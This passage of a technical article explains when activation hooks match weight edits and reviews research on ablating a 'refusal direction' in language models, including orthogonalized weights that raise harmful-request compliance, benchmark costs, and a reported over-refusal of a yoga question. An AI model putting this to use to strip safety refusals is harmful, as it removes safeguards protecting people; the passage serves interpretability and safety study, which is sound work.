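The theorem also requires a hook after the last addition to the residual stream. Without it, any component along r̂ that the final MLP block writes reaches the unembedding matrix in the hooked model but not in the edited one.

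Some models use one stored matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, so removing r̂ from the embedding also removes it from the unembedding. This changes the output only if the unembedding's input has a component along r̂. The stream itself has none, but a final normalization usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale before the unembedding, which can introduce one. For instance, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), scales of 1 and 2 turn (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r̂. The hooked model's original unembedding uses that component to compute token scores and the edited one ignores it, so the two models' probabilities can differ.

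### A hook at one layer only

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, explain that a projection hook after a single block has no direct counterpart in the weights because the hook also changes what the skip path carries, and the skip path has no weight matrix to edit. The complete edit keeps r̂ out of the residual stream from the start, so the skip path has no r̂ component to remove.

Editing every writer up to the hooked layer does not reproduce the single hook either. Such an edit changes the stream that earlier blocks read, so their outputs change too. In the examples so far, t was fixed at (1, 0). If the block instead computes t from the stream as t = (x₁ − x₂, 0), then t is still (1, 0) for the original stream (2, 1) but becomes (1.4, 0) for the ablated stream (0.8, −0.6).

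| Intervention | t | Stream after the block | Component along r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook after the block only | (1, 0) | (0.48, −0.36) | 0 |
| Edit to W only | (1, 0) | (1.68, 1.24) | 2 |
| Edits to the embedding and W | (1.4, 0) | (0.352, −0.264) | 0 |
| Hooks after the embedding and the block | (1.4, 0) | (0.352, −0.264) | 0 |

Only the last two rows, the single hook and the complete edit, have the same component at this point. It is zero in both, so measuring it alone could not tell them apart, although their vectors are different.

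### Directions that differ by layer

Arditi and colleagues use one r̂ throughout the model, while other work uses a different direction at each layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) defines both addition and ablation using a separate vector r(k) for each layer k. Glass and colleagues compute one direction per layer, then select which to use.

The step from line 4 to line 5 fails when the hooks remove different directions. Suppose the first hook removes r̂₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the second removes r̂₂ = (1, 0). After the first hook, the stream is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂₁ but a component of 0.8 along r̂₂. The block then adds (1, 2), giving (1.8, 1.4), and the second hook changes this to (0, 1.4). Orthogonalizing W against r̂₂ instead changes the block's contribution to (0, 2), so the edited model's stream is (0.8, 1.4), which keeps the 0.8 that was there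 before the block.

Neither version removes both directions. The second hook's output, (0, 1.4), has a component of 1.12 along r̂₁, which the block wrote back after the first hook removed it. When all the hooks or edited matrices use the same direction, the later ones keep out what the earlier ones removed, but here they use different directions.

### Partial removal

Glass and colleagues also describe an edit that removes only a fraction a of the direction, W − a·r̂r̂ᵀW, where a lies between 0 and 1. This edit changes one matrix's contribution in the same way as removing a fraction a of the component from the activation. The two methods differ over the whole residual stream, because a hook after every addition shrinks the same component repeatedly.

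With a = 0.5 and t still (1, 0), the embedding supplies a component of 2 along r̂ and W supplies 2.2. Editing both matrices halves each contribution once, giving 1 + 1.1 = 2.1. With hooks instead, the first hook halves 2 to 1, the block adds 2.2, and the second hook halves 3.2 to 1.6. In general, a contribution that passes k hooks keeps (1 − a)^k of its component along r̂, while the weight edit keeps 1 − a of it regardless of how many layers follow. Both factors are zero when a = 1, so the theorem holds for complete removal but not for fractions between 0 and 1.

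### Normalization between the matrix and the stream

The proof assumes that the output of W is added directly to the stream. It still holds if the output is first multiplied by a fixed number, since projecting a vector and then doubling it gives the same result as doubling it and then projecting it. But it doesn't cover some models that normalize a block's output before adding it, because normalization divides the output by a number that depends on the output itself.

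RMS normalization, a commonly used method, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. In the hooked model, it turns Wt = (1, 2) into about (0.63, 1.26), and the hook then removes the r̂ component, leaving (−0.20, 0.15). In the edited model, normalization starts from the shorter vector W't = (−0.32, 0.24) and scales it up to (−1.13, 0.85). Both results are perpendicular to r̂, but the second is more than five times as long because r̂ was removed before normalization, which then rescaled the remainder.

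The learned scale that follows can also bring r̂ back. Scales of 1 and 2 turn (−1.13, 0.85) into (−1.13, 1.70), which has a component of 0.68 along r̂, even though W' cannot write along that direction. Zhu and Khalili show that the scale parameter can absorb only a diagonal matrix, one that multiplies each coordinate separately. The off-diagonal entries of I − r̂r̂ᵀ are −0.48 here, so the scale cannot absorb it. The matrix would be diagonal only if r̂ lay along one coordinate axis, and there is no reason to expect that of a direction computed from differences between averages.

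### Rounding

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In bfloat16, 0.6 becomes 0.6015625 and 0.8 becomes 0.80078125, so the stored r̂ has a squared length of about 1.0031 instead of 1. Projecting with this vector multiplies the component along it by 1 − 1.0031, so a component of 2 becomes roughly −0.006 instead of 0.

A weight edit has its own rounding error because the software stores W' in the model's number format. The second column of W' should be (−0.48, 0.36), but rounding to bfloat16 makes it (−0.48046875, 0.359375), which has a component of about −0.0008 along the exact r̂. The first column happens to stay perpendicular to r̂ after rounding.

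The two methods introduce rounding errors at different points. Saving the edited weights rounds each of them once, so every prompt runs with the same slightly wrong matrix. The hook leaves the weights alone but rounds a new activation after each addition. Given the theorem, the two models' scores should therefore agree within a tolerance, but not bit for bit. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the replies may have little in common from that token on.

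Quantizing to fewer bits makes the rounding coarser. Glass and colleagues say that quantization might damage an embedded edit at least as much as fine-tuning does, but their experiments tested fine-tuning, not quantization.

### A constant vector is a bias

Subtracting a fixed vector has a much simpler counterpart in the weights. Many linear layers compute Wt + b, where the bias b is a stored vector that does not depend on the input. If a hook subtracts c from the stream after such a layer has written to it, then

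```
x_pre + (Wt + b) − c = x_pre + Wt + (b − c)
```

Changing the bias from b to b − c therefore gives the same result as the hook for every t and x_pre. For example, suppose x_pre = (2, 1), Wt = (1, 2), b = 0 and c = 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6). The hook subtracts c from (3, 3), which gives (1.8, 1.4). The edited layer outputs (1, 2) − (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.2, 0.4), and adding this to (2, 1) also gives (1.8, 1.4).

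This equality holds for any x_pre, so it applies to a hook at a single layer, where the projection theorem fails. Each layer can also have its own vector and bias. But the bias has the same faults as subtraction. For example, it removes 2 from a component whether that component is 0.6 or 2.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used the equality in practice. The method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, in a direction associated with truthful answers. The shifts are fixed, so after the output matrix maps them to the width of the residual stream, they add up to one constant vector per layer. Setting the bias of each layer's output matrix to that vector therefore builds the intervention into the model.

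Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Why Steering Works* that a steering vector is equivalent to a change in bias. They describe steering and weight edits with one formula, in which editing the matrix changes the layer's output by ΔWh and editing the bias changes it by Δb. Only the change from the matrix edit depends on the layer's input h.

Glass and colleagues write that activation addition "cannot be absorbed into weights". The two statements are compatible if "weights" means only the matrices. If W't = Wt − c for every t, then setting t = 0 gives c = 0. So no edit to the matrix can add a nonzero constant to the output for every input, but an edit to the bias can. Many language models have no bias terms in these layers, so there the edit adds a parameter to the architecture instead of changing an existing one. The code in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*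 (2025) does this by giving a layer one extra trainable vector, which it adds to the layer's output at every position.

In some cases, a constant added before attention also comes out as a constant. The shares aⱼ in attention's weighted average sum to one, so if every value vector vⱼ gets the same extra vector s, then

```
Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + s) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + s·Σ aⱼ = Σ aⱼvⱼ + s
```

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives this result for multi-head attention and states that the derivation ignores the normalization before the block. With normalization, adding the same vector to two different streams can change the values by different amounts.

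The result also requires s at every position. If only some tokens have it, the output shifts by s times the share of attention those tokens receive. For a token that gives them 30% of its attention, the shift is 0.3s, but for another token it may be zero.

### Edits that no fixed bias or projection can reproduce

A bias acts on every token the model processes, including those in the prompt, which is why the baked-in version of Inference-Time Intervention differs from the original method. According to the documentation of *honest llama*, the project's code repository, the two are not exactly comparable because they edit activations at slightly different times, and using the biases only for tokens after the prompt would follow the original more closely. Another implementation, documented on IBM's page *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, has a setting for which tokens to steer. The options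 include all tokens, those after the prompt and the last few. Of these, only "all" can match a constant bias.

Suppose a hook changes the activation at position 5 by c and leaves position 6 alone. An equivalent bias would have to be both c and zero. An orthogonalized matrix can't reproduce this hook either, because it applies the same projection at both positions. Even if the two activations are identical, the hook can treat them differently by counting tokens, but Wt + b must give the same output for the same t.

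Saved weights also cannot reproduce a hook that other software turns on for some prompts and off for others. That choice is not a function of the activation, and saved weights contain the edit for every prompt or for none.

Conditions on the activation itself need a separate argument, since directional ablation also removes different amounts from different activations and still has a weight edit. The criterion that Zhu and Khalili give is that a linear layer can absorb a change precisely when the change is affine, meaning that it has the form Mx + c for a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector c. For a hook that acts on the output of a linear layer,

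```
M(Wt + b) + c = (MW)t + (Mb + c)
```

so MW becomes the new weight matrix and Mb + c the new bias. Ablation has M = I − r̂r̂ᵀ and c = 0. Subtracting 2r̂ has M = I and c = −2r̂.

*Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, a LessWrong post, compares applying a fixed coefficient to every token with selective methods, which act on a token or not depending on its projection onto a direction. A toy selective rule removes the r̂ component only when it is above 1.5. This rule leaves (0, 0) and (1, 0) unchanged, because their components are 0 and 0.6, but moves (3, 0), whose component is 1.8, to (1.92, −1.44). An affine map that fixes the first two points must also fix (3, 0), which lies on the same line, so no choice of M and c can reproduce the rule.

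Scaling an edit by the activation's length can make it non-affine even without a threshold. *VERS* (2026) replaces the current activation h with h + α‖h‖N, where N is a unit vector and α is a coefficient. An affine map that sends zero to zero must send h and −h to opposite vectors. This map sends zero to zero but adds the same vector to h and −h because they have the same length, so it is not affine. VERS makes the change only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, after a minimum number of generated tokens, so the edit also depends on position.

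Zhu and Khalili prove a more general result for edits of the form x + α∇f(x), where the gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which a score f rises fastest. Such an edit is affine exactly when f is a polynomial of degree at most two, because an affine gradient means that f has constant second derivatives. An edit from a score with a cubic term therefore has no exact equivalent in a linear layer. The result covers both operations in this section. With α = 1, the linear score f(x) = −2r̂ᵀx has the constant gradient −2r̂, which gives the fixed subtraction. The quadratic score f(x) = −½(r̂ᵀx)² has the gradient −r̂(r̂ᵀx), which gives directional ablation.

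This result applies to folding an edit into an existing linear layer. Retraining a whole network might still imitate a conditional edit, because its MLP blocks are nonlinear and can respond differently on either side of a threshold. The retrained weights would only approximate the edit, though, and the equivalence proof does not show how closely.

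## Controlled experiments on refusal

The equivalence proof establishes when a hook and a weight edit give the same outputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model stops refusing once r̂ is removed. Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They first intervened on activations. To test whether the model needs the direction in order to refuse, they ablated r̂ at every layer and every token while each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They then added r while the model responded to 100 harmless instructions, to test whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal. The test requests did not overlap with those used to compute the direction, and the models always generated the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain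 the differences.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction made refusals much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

### Measuring a refusal

Arditi and colleagues gave each reply a refusal score and a safety score. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" anywhere, and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to recognise harmful content, labels the reply safe, and 0 if it labels it unsafe.

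The refusal and safety scores can differ. Ablation lowered Llama-3 8B's average refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01, but its safety score fell only from 0.97 to 0.15. So at least 14 of the 100 replies contained no refusal phrase and nothing that Llama Guard classified as harmful. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with edited weights explained that there is none. The opposite also happens. An edited Qwen 72B began one reply with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer.

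Gibberish is a worse problem for phrase matching. Random characters contain no apology and no harmful content, so they get the same two scores as the flat-Earth reply. A low refusal score therefore means little unless someone also checks that the model still writes sensible text.

With 100 requests, a measured rate of 15% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between models could be noise.

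### Edited weights and the system prompt

The next experiments used orthogonalized weights instead of a hook. Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and used its classifier to calculate the attack success rate, the share of requests the model complied with. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the text that software places before the conversation. The researchers also measured the rate without this prompt, since anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

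| Model | Original weights, with system prompt | Edited weights, with system prompt | Edited weights, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The same edited Llama-2 7B model complied with 127 requests without its default system prompt and 36 with it. Arditi and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording explained the difference, since Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. When they gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the compliance rate fell from 79.2% to 75.5% for Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% for Qwen 14B, much smaller drops than in Llama 2.

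Arditi and colleagues then tried 12 system prompts. Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, though they did not determine why.

The edited Llama-2 70B complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. Because a complete edit keeps r̂ out of the residual stream, whatever prevented it from complying with the rest must have worked through other directions. These models, at least, could still decline requests without r̂.

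### Side effects on capability

Arditi and colleagues also used the edited weights to check whether the models had become worse at anything else. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, ARC of science questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA asks about matters on which people often hold false beliefs. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by these numbers of points:

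| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most of the changes in the first three columns are too small to distinguish from noise. The smaller models did not all come through as well. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, both statistically significant, and across all 13 models the fall on TruthfulQA ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points. (All these tests left out the formatting that marks turns in a chat, following the practice of a public leaderboard, so the changes are more informative than the scores themselves.)

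TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. One of its questions asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise. The edited version answered that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments might keep quiet about aliens. Making a model less likely to object to a question can evidently make it less accurate as well as less cautious.

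But part of that loss comes from the choice of direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ablated mean-difference directions in seven newer models, which lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They also found directions by optimization, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. Ablating these directions was about as effective at stopping refusals, but lowered TruthfulQA scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. The mean difference apparently contains something besides refusal that truthful answers depend on.

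### Why subtraction disturbs a model more

Benchmarks with right answers can miss damage to a model's ordinary writing, so Arditi and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is lower when the model predicts text better.

One experiment compared three versions of each model: the original, one with orthogonalized weights, and one with the fixed vector r subtracted from its activations at a single layer. On text that the original Llama-3 8B had generated, the loss was 0.195 for the original, 0.213 with orthogonalized weights and 0.441 with subtraction. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 82%, 81% and 64% for the correct next token. Both interventions lowered the refusal score to 0.01, so subtraction raised the loss more without removing more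 refusals.

The earlier toy example, in which r has length 5, shows a likely reason. Its two averages have these components along r̂:

| Average | Original component | After subtracting r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Harmless | 1.4 | −3.6 | 0 |

Subtraction works well for the harmful activations, but it pushes the harmless ones far below anything the later layers usually receive. Ablation leaves both groups only 1.4 below the normal harmless level. Arditi and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted activations from Gemma 7B.

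All 13 models had a higher loss with subtraction than with ablation, both on their own text and on web text. But on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model-written answers, four of the five Llama models had a slightly lower loss with subtraction. Loss can fall for reasons unrelated to damage. When Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to comply with harmful requests, its loss on Alpaca fell from 1.912 to 1.626. They suspect this happened because the fine-tuning answers were similar in style to Alpaca's.

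### When zero is the wrong target

The 13 transformers mostly still worked after ablation. Marshall and colleagues, who object to setting the component along the refusal direction to zero, repeated the experiment on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. This model is a recurrent network, which passes a running state from token to token instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. After ablation, it produced disconnected digits, punctuation and fragments of words.

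Their own edit, which uses the harmless average as its target, restored coherent text, and the model complied with the request. The direction was therefore usable, and ablation had failed because it treats zero as the absence of refusal. This is why they call refusal an affine function rather than a linear one. Their example of the failure comes from a single recurrent model, so it is weak evidence of how often ablation would fail in transformers.

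They tested their method on ten models and asked Llama 3 70B to judge whether each reply was a refusal. When they used plain activation addition on Llama-3 8B, harmful prompts still produced more refusals than harmless ones at the same setting. With the affine edit, the setting determined the refusal rate almost regardless of the prompt. The remaining gap between harmful and harmless prompts could mean that the vector was imperfect or that ablation had not erased all information about refusal. A more elaborate method of erasing linear information did not close the gap, and in many cases made the results worse.

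### More than one direction

Even if ablating one direction stops refusals, other directions may do the same. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such directions and required each one to pass two tests. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They found cones of directions that pass. A cone here contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … of a few perpendicular vectors in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

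A cone sounds like proof that refusal has several dimensions, but a very simple rule can produce one. Suppose a toy model works like this:

```
refuse if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

harmful prompt:   (1, 1)   sum 2   refuses
harmless prompt:  (0, 0)   sum 0   answers
```

Ablating (1, 0) from the harmful activation leaves (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so the model answers. Ablating (0, 1) has the same effect. Ablating r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.16, −0.12), whose sum is 0.04, so the model also answers. Adding twice any of these vectors to the harmless activation makes the model refuse. Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes both tests, although the decision depends only on x₁ + x₂.

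Wollschläger and colleagues use a stricter criterion they call representational independence, which two directions meet only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across layers. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because later layers can compute one from the other, so removing the first may change the second further on, even though it does not at the point of removal. They report several refusal directions that meet the criterion, which is stronger evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are.

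*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of some ability, and for requests that are too vague. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them had much the same effect of increasing refusals, including unwanted ones. Ablating them did reveal a difference, because removing one direction left other refusal components in place.

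The toy rule makes that contrast less surprising. Adding enough of almost any suitable vector will push an activation over a threshold, so addition is a poor test of whether two directions are the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. It found a core of features common to all the kinds of refusal, and others specific to each category that influence the style of the refusal.

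### Models that reason before they answer

The models in these experiments start their reply straight after the prompt, so they have to begin refusing or complying from the first word. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

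The experiment used 1,946 clearly harmful and borderline prompts. Each model generated five chains of thought per prompt, and then five answers from each chain. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for specific, convincing compliance. In all four models, scores varied less among answers from the same chain than among answers from different chains, whereas the variation would be equal if the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

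Small differences in wording could greatly change the score. In one example from a DeepSeek model, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each.

Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5–30% of their original value, compared with an average of under 1% for Arditi and colleagues' models on tests other than TruthfulQA. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in these models. They relied on one automated judge and counted unfinished answers as 0, which would make ablation look less effective if it left more answers unfinished. Three of the four models had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, so GPT-OSS-20B was the only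 one trained directly by reinforcement learning.

### What the direction represents

Ablation and addition experiments show that changing the component along r̂ changes whether a model refuses, but they don't show what the component represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing the direction, and that the underlying concept could be harm, danger or nothing with a simple name. In the yoga reply, the model may have represented yoga as dangerous, or it may have started to refuse and then generated the usual reason.

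The way Arditi and colleagues computed the direction cannot show whether it represents harm or refusal, because the models generally refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages therefore mixes both properties. They also report that the direction is present in base models, which have not yet had chat training and do not refuse harmful requests. That would make sense if the direction originally represented something like harm and later training connected it to refusal.

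Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such cases for three chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests that the model had answered. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The models therefore seemed to represent harmfulness at the first position and the decision to refuse at the second.

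Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. Adding either one to ordinary harmless requests caused refusals, so that test could not distinguish them. In a second test, they took a harmless instruction, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions change different things.

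Arditi and colleagues appended a meaningless string of characters, optimized to prevent refusal, to 128 harmful requests and ran them on Qwen 1.8B. Activations at the last token became much less aligned with the refusal direction, falling to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment used only one optimized string and one small model, but it shows that changing the prompt alone can reduce alignment with the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that certain attacks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

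In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared abstention when a question is ambiguous, when the model lacks the knowledge, and when an answer would be unsafe. They built each pair of questions from the same template, so the two differed only in the phrase that gave a reason to abstain. Random vectors had no effect, and directions from these pairs had larger effects than directions from separately collected datasets, whose averages also differ in topic and style.

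In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.19 between the safety and knowledge directions and 0.09 between safety and ambiguity. Two random vectors in a space of 2,560 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the directions probably overlap, but far less than the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues measured between safety and knowledge refusals. The two studies used different prompts, and Son and colleagues reported the layer where agreement was greatest, while Itai and colleagues chose the layers where steering worked best. It is still unclear how much the kinds of refusal have in common.

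Even a small overlap can change a model's answers. When asked who played a nonexistent character, Qwen3-4B originally responded that it could not recall her. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it named a made-up actress.

Researchers have also begun using ablation to study behaviour unrelated to harmful requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Ablating the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

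## Experiments on what later layers do with an edited activation

A refusal rate shows that an edit changed a model's replies, but not what the layers between the edit and the reply computed. After a hook replaces an activation, the later layers apply the same weights to a different vector, so their outputs change too. These changes can weaken the edit, and some of them stay in memory after the hook is removed.

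### Following one edit

Ablating r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) from the toy activation (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), which is the part of (2, 1) perpendicular to r̂. In most models, the next block starts by normalizing the stream. RMS normalization turns the original vector into (1.26, 0.63) and the ablated one into (1.13, −0.85). The perpendicular part had length 1 in both runs before this step. Afterwards it has length 0.63 in the original run and 1.41 in the ablated run, so removing one component has more than doubled everything else. (In a real stream, thousands of numbers wide, r̂ usually accounts for much less of the vector's length and the rescaling is smaller.)

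The MLP block then receives the normalized vector. A neuron with input weights (0, 1) that outputs zero for negative sums gives 0.63 in the original run and 0 in the ablated run. The ablated run therefore lacks that neuron's contribution to the stream, which may have been along directions unrelated to r̂.

In the attention block, an edit can change how much weight each earlier token gets and what its value vector contributes. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) derives when the weights change if a hook adds the same vector to attention's input at every token. The addition changes each query by r_q and each key by r_k, so the score between tokens i and j becomes

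```
(qᵢ + r_q)·(kⱼ + r_k) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·r_k + r_q·kⱼ + r_q·r_k
```

For a given query, the second and fourth terms are the same for every earlier token. Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax, so only the third term can affect the attention weights, and it does so exactly when it differs between tokens. Directional ablation removes a different amount from each token, so the second and fourth terms also differ between tokens and can change the weights.

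Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured which of these routes matters when a hook subtracts a fixed refusal vector at every token. For each new token, they ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights. They then ran it with steering but made it use the stored weights. They repeated this with value vectors, and in another test they removed the vector's direct contribution from the input to each MLP block. The attack success rates on 100 harmful requests were:

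| What steering could not change | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full steering) | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| Attention weights | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Value vectors | 6% | 25% | 33% |
| MLP inputs, directly | 57% | 9% | 50% |

Across these tests and matching ones on harmless requests, freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.83%, compared with 64% for freezing the value vectors. The refusal vector therefore worked mostly by changing the information passed between tokens, and much less by changing which tokens received attention. The experiment used subtraction and did not test whether attention weights matter more for ablation.

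Cheng and colleagues also compared a mean-difference vector with two trained vectors. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that transmitted their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. Connections found for one vector also worked for the others. Vectors with quite different directions can evidently cause much the same computation in later layers.

Later layers may also transform an edit. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a separate steering vector for each layer and found that many of them improved reasoning by similar amounts. But the shift that an early vector caused soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, so the early vector was not simply reproducing the later ones.

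### Writing the component back

If a hook projects out r̂ at one layer only, later blocks can write along r̂ again. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) compared removal at one layer with removal at all layers in Qwen2.5-7B, measuring the log-odds that the model would begin its reply with a refusal. On 64 harmful prompts, the average before removal was 4.94, or about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing. Removing the direction from every prompt token at one layer lowered it to −4.06, or about 58 to 1 against. Removal at every layer lowered it to −12.64, or about 300,000 to 1 against. Later layers writing along r̂ again probably explains part of the difference, but all-layer removal also affects the layers before the one used for single-layer removal.

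An unedited writer matrix can have the same effect. Each layer of GPT-OSS-20B has several alternative MLPs, called experts. When Yamaguchi and colleagues orthogonalized the model's weights, they edited every expert's output matrix separately, using the same direction.

Later layers can also counteract an ablation without restoring the removed component, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. It also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the tests to individual attention heads and a broad sample of text. It found self-repair in many later layers of different models, but the compensation was noisy and incomplete. A small group of "erasure" neurons,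 which cancel what earlier components write, accounted for some of it.

A later neuron that erases a head's signal can appear to repair the loss of that signal, even if no neuron switches on. Suppose the head writes a signal of strength λ, where 1 is its normal strength, and the neuron contributes 0.5 − 2λ to the answer. The neuron contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is removed. A researcher who saw this rise of 2 in an ablation experiment might describe the neuron as a backup for the head. But the same formula gives its contribution in both cases, and the rise occurs because the −2λ term becomes zero.

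Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They had four models judge statements true or false and varied the strength of the neurons most responsible for the verdict. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true and a matching false statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later components depended on λ. Of these 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Normalization, which earlier work had credited with part of self-repair, explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

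The evidence covers one task, read at a single token, and components chosen because their output vocabulary related to truth or falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the straight-line rule failed beyond λ = −1. Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, whereas λ = 0 sets it to the midpoint between the harmful and harmless averages. With the earlier toy averages of 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones, the midpoint is 3.9 and each average is 2.5 away from it, so a component of zero corresponds to λ = −3.9/2.5 = −1.56. Ablation would therefore overshoot the harmless average and leave the range in which the rule held.

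A complete weight edit, or a hook after every addition to the residual stream, prevents any block from restoring the component along r̂. Later layers can still change what they write along other directions. For example, a neuron that is activated by r̂ and suppresses refusal by writing along a different direction would stop doing so after the ablation. Both methods would cause this, since they give later layers the same input.

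Even steering that stays on throughout a reply can lose its effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to steer models away from a prompt's topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes (at a rate of 3.8%) wrote a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Setting 26 of the model's features to zero reduced the share of replies with more than one attempt at an answer by 25%.

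### What remains in the KV cache

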